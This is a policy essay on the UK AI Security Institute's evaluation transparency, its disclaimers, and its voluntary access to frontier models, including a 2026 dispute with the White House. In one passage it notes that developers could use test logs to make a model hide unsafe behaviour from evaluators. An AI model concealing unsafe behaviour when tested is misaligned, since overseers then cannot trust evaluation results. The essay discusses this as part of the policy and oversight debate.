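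Evaluators can be open about how they test without publishing their questions, which is roughly the Canadian AI Safety Institute's position in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published online by Canada's industry ministry (ISED). The institute would make transparency the default and have evaluators explain a test's purpose, methods, settings and limitations, along with any conflicts of interest. Evaluators would withhold test questions and attack methods that could help criminals, but share more with developers and trusted public bodies. They would also report margins of error. A score of 83 out of 100, for instance, has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scores 87 may be no better. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) similarly argued for sharing some kinds of information with other countries' institutes,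 withholding others and deciding the rest case by case.

AISI released Inspect, its testing software, in 2024, and in June 2026 it published a guide to its wider technical systems, with links to open-source code. Other people can now build similar tests, although they cannot repeat AISI's most sensitive ones. Some of that secrecy seems unavoidable, but it would be easier to accept if an independent body with security clearance checked the confidential work and reported publicly on its quality.

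### "Peace of mind"

The publicity for AISI's launch was much more confident than the disclaimer. The government said the UK's work on AI protections would give the British people "peace of mind" that they could enjoy the technology's benefits safely. It also said developers would no longer be "marking their own homework".

In the government's defence, it did not promise that any particular model would be safe. People can reasonably feel reassured that an independent body is looking for dangers, even if it does not certify products. AISI did provide an outside check on companies that had mostly been testing their own models.

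Still, members of the public who heard that a "Safety Institute" was testing AI would probably assume that a tested system had passed. The homework comparison encourages this assumption because marking homework means giving a mark, but AISI's evaluations have no pass mark. The Command Paper given to Parliament the same day was more accurate, but far fewer people will have read it, especially the definitions at the end.

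Later publicity has been more careful. In December 2025 the UK Government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* described AISI's findings as "visible proof" of the country's commitment to responsible AI, which is a claim about effort rather than safety. The accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, emphasised that safeguards were improving but acknowledged that every system tested was still vulnerable.

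### The disclaimer in recent reports

In its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI explained the limits of that particular test rather than repeating its original statement that it won't designate a system as safe. The model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. But the simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. AISI also expected the model to do better with a larger computing budget.

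The Trends Report has similar caveats. AISI said it might be underestimating what models could do, partly because it often could not fine-tune them, even though it had described fine-tuning access as important in October 2024. It added that models may change after release and that the versions it tested sometimes had different safeguards from the public ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar point about versions.

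These caveats are more useful than the general disclaimer because readers can learn from them how a result might be wrong. But they cover only the scientific reasons for caution. The Mythos evaluation does not mention who is responsible for releasing the model. That omission hardly matters when AISI is reporting a dangerous capability, since nobody is likely to mistake the report for approval. The original disclaimer would matter more if AISI reported that it had found nothing wrong.

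## Could the institute do its work without legal powers?

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it can test one before release only if the developer agrees. This arrangement has given AISI better access to models than almost any other government body has, but it has also broken down several times, most seriously in September 2026.

### What the companies agreed to

AISI's access dates from a meeting in Downing Street in May 2023, before the institute existed. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Rishi Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let British officials test their latest models before release. When Sunak announced the deal in June, he described it more loosely, saying the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

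Officials asked for the models' weights, which would have allowed deeper tests. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments might then ask for it too. Officials dropped the request once it was clear they could run their tests through a chat interface. The two sides also compromised on secrecy. The companies would not log AISI's tests, since they could use the logs to make a model hide unsafe behaviour. In return, AISI's testers would not type in classified information, and would ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Officials came to believe that keeping the companies friendly was more important than pushing them.

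The public agreement came at the Bletchley summit on 2 November 2023, in the UK government's chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). It names ten countries, the EU and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately). They "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, acknowledged that new models should be assessed before and after release, and expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice. No company promises to give any government an unreleased model. The statement also doesn't set a timetable, describe what access would involve, or say what should happen after a bad result.

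In the document, governments recognised a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place for models "developed within their countries", under their own laws. Countries where people only use the models kept their responsibility to protect their citizens, and could expect to receive the results where sharing them was safe. Most of the leading developers are American, so on this reading the US government has the main responsibility for overseeing the testing.

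In firmer terms, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the UK's "privileged access". The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, called it a plan that everyone had agreed. However, UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was binding.

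The companies' statements of welcome, which the UK government published with the launch, were warm but general. Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely" with AISI, Microsoft was committed to supporting it, and Meta hoped it would help develop "workable benchmarks". None of the statements mentioned unreleased models. The companies may have promised more in private, but anyone trying to hold them to those promises would have had to rely on the Prime Minister's description.

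Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned at the summit that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability. Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be necessary, but wanted to move quickly without laws for the time being, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023).

### The first complaints

AI companies were the first to complain publicly. In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that they wanted AISI to speed up, and to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault. Gale (2024) summarised the story for *China Daily* in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, replied on LinkedIn that companies had agreed to governments testing their models before release, and that AISI was putting this into practice. A government spokesperson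 added that if AISI found risks, the government would expect companies "to take any relevant action ahead of launching".

Hogarth's reply addressed whether the tests should happen, which the companies hadn't asked. Their point was reasonable, because it's hard to plan a product launch around a test of unknown length. The spokesperson did answer the question about bad results, but only by saying "expect", which is about as strong a word as a body without legal powers can use.

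Marc Warner ran Faculty AI, a London company contracted to help AISI test whether models would breach their own safety guidelines. He told the *Guardian* that AISI had made a "really great start" but could end up "on the hook" for testing everything, with a growing backlog. He wanted it to set standards that other governments and companies could test against. The science department replied that governments had a key role in testing and that the UK was leading the effort. Days later, AISI acknowledged in its approach paper that it could not test every model and would concentrate on the most advanced.

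Faculty would presumably gain from a larger market for outside testing, but Warner was right about capacity. The problems with his proposal in 2024 were that the field had few agreed methods to turn into standards, and that a standard changes little unless a law or a customer requires companies to meet it. Part of his proposal has happened anyway. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, AISI's testing software.

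Politico published the most damaging story in April 2024. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, only Google DeepMind had shared models with AISI before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without first letting AISI test it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that their main relationship was with the American institute.

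It is harder to say whether anyone broke a promise. The published statement doesn't contain one, but the government had repeatedly said in public that the companies had agreed to pre-release testing, and the replies that Politico quoted did not deny it. OpenAI and Anthropic had also been at the Downing Street meeting, so it's fair to say that they fell short of an expectation they had helped to create. The case against Meta is weaker because it was not one of the three companies at that meeting. Politico's count may also have been incomplete, since companies and AISI both keep work on unreleased models secret.

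The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* on 28 May 2024, just before the general election. Research Professional News reported that the committee praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get access to developers' future models.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal

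Earlier that month, the Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed replacing the voluntary arrangement with a legal one. In its post *Safety first?*, it asked Parliament to give AISI and other regulators two powers.

With legal powers, AISI could compel companies to hand over models, training data and documentation. It usually tested models by prompting them, without seeing their training data, which makes it harder to predict what else a model might be able to do. The UK could make access a condition of operating in its market of nearly 70 million people, though the Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted it to align its rules with those of the US and the EU.

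The other power would let them block a release, attach conditions to it or take an unsafe product off the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared the existing system to one in which drug companies set the standards for testing their own new drugs and no regulator can refuse approval. It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and suggested that a levy on the industry might be necessary.

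The power to demand access is much easier to justify on current science than the power to block releases. Parliament would have to define which models the access power covered, but only the power to block releases would require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. If that power worked like drug approval, with companies having to show that their products are safe, it would also require evidence that AISI's tests can't yet supply. A narrower power to stop a release after testers find a serious danger would be more practical because it wouldn't require proof of safety.

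Ministers had already said that they planned "future binding requirements" for AI, so they and the Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed mainly about timing.

### What AISI has been able to test

Access improved after the Politico story. By November 2024 AISI had tested 16 models. TIME reported that it tested at least three of them before launch (Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1). *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that officials said companies came forward because AISI was "world leading". The officials also thought that the legislation ministers had promised would make it easier to work with more companies. By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 systems.

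Cooperation was still uneven. Google DeepMind had cooperated when others had not, but in March 2025 its parent company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its safety commitments. The company told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after release. So a company's cooperation on one model did not reliably predict its cooperation on the next. In September 2025, Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, wrote that no rulebook required developers to share their models, though OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with testing bodies.

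The high point came in April 2026, when AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had decided not to release to the public because of what hackers might do with it. AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This is good evidence for the voluntary approach. A law that covered only models on sale in the UK might not have applied to Mythos.

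By then the US government was becoming more interested in testing too. In May, Olson (2026) reported in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI had agreed to give American officials early access to new models. Olson argued that Britain was better placed to do the testing.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies". The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and offered it only to a group of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports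 that the dispute also affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

The request contradicted Sunak's account of what the summit had agreed, but it was closer to the statement itself, which put the developer's home government first. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted 17 days without access and concluded that AISI can no longer take it for granted. AISI now needs the American government's goodwill as well as that of the companies, which was all it needed in 2024.

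### The case for staying voluntary

The original argument for working without legal powers was speed, and it has held up fairly well. AISI was testing models within months of its launch. Legislation would have taken longer and required a legal definition of "frontier AI" when the science department had no technical threshold for it. Any definition written in 2023 would probably be out of date by now.

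Trust matters because testers benefit from more than a copy of the model. Help from the developer's engineers, advance notice of releases and versions with the safeguards turned off are also useful. A law could require some of this, but a reluctant company could supply only what the law listed. It might also share fewer of its worries with a body that could block its product.

Companies also benefit from the present arrangement. AISI's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and most developers would rather hear about a flaw before launch. The arrangement works only as long as AISI's testing is useful enough to justify the effort of cooperating, and its testers now compete with other public bodies and American non-profits.

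A British law might not reach the right companies, since most of the leading models come from firms in the US and China. A firm that disliked the UK's demands could release its models there later, or not at all. AISI would then lose early access to systems that might still affect the UK, for instance through cyberattacks from abroad. A law also would not have settled the September dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to choose between a British legal duty and a White House request, and it's far from obvious that they would have followed British law.

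### The case for powers

A voluntary system works best with the companies that need the least oversight. A developer that has cut corners on safety has the most reason to refuse AISI access, and it can legally do so. AISI's good relations with OpenAI and Anthropic don't help much with such a developer.

Depending on goodwill may also affect how AISI behaves. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary regime. TIME also found that AISI often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings. AISI's published record is fairly reassuring, but a tester with a legal right of access would risk less by criticising companies bluntly.

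In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation also doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of powers over model access, mandatory incident reporting, and power to restrict or halt deployment. It wanted government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

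The committee acknowledged that the main foreign developers are outside the UK's jurisdiction. The usual answer, given by the Ada Lovelace Institute, is to make access a condition of doing business in Britain. That would probably work for ordinary commercial products, whose developers want British customers, but it would not work for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to Americans.

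On balance, the case for requiring companies to give AISI access and report incidents is stronger than the case for requiring AISI's approval before release. Companies that already cooperate would lose little from a duty that made the others do the same. Requiring approval would change AISI's relationship with all of them, and would depend on judgements that its tests can't yet support.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could also become less dependent on early access. It could help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, certified by the national accreditation body. It could also do more research on verification and on tracing what AI agents do. This approach resembles Warner's 2024 proposal. It would make another interruption to early access less damaging, but it would not replace pre-release testing, because British firms would also need developers' permission to see unreleased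 models.

### Legislation

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. When TIME published its article in January 2025, Labour had been in government for six months and had not brought a bill to Parliament.

In October 2026, soon after the dispute with the White House, the government announced a package of AI security measures that included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). It also tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world. If Parliament passes it in that form, the government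 will have a legal basis for the kind of testing that AISI now does by consent, although the clause may be hard to enforce against a company in California.

The UK still has no general law on frontier AI safety, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in November. The committee thought the UK might need a combination of measures, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety. It is now gathering evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure a convention in 2027. Events in the autumn showed how much AISI's access depends on the US government. A convention could help with this in a way that a British law can't, but only if the US agreed to it.
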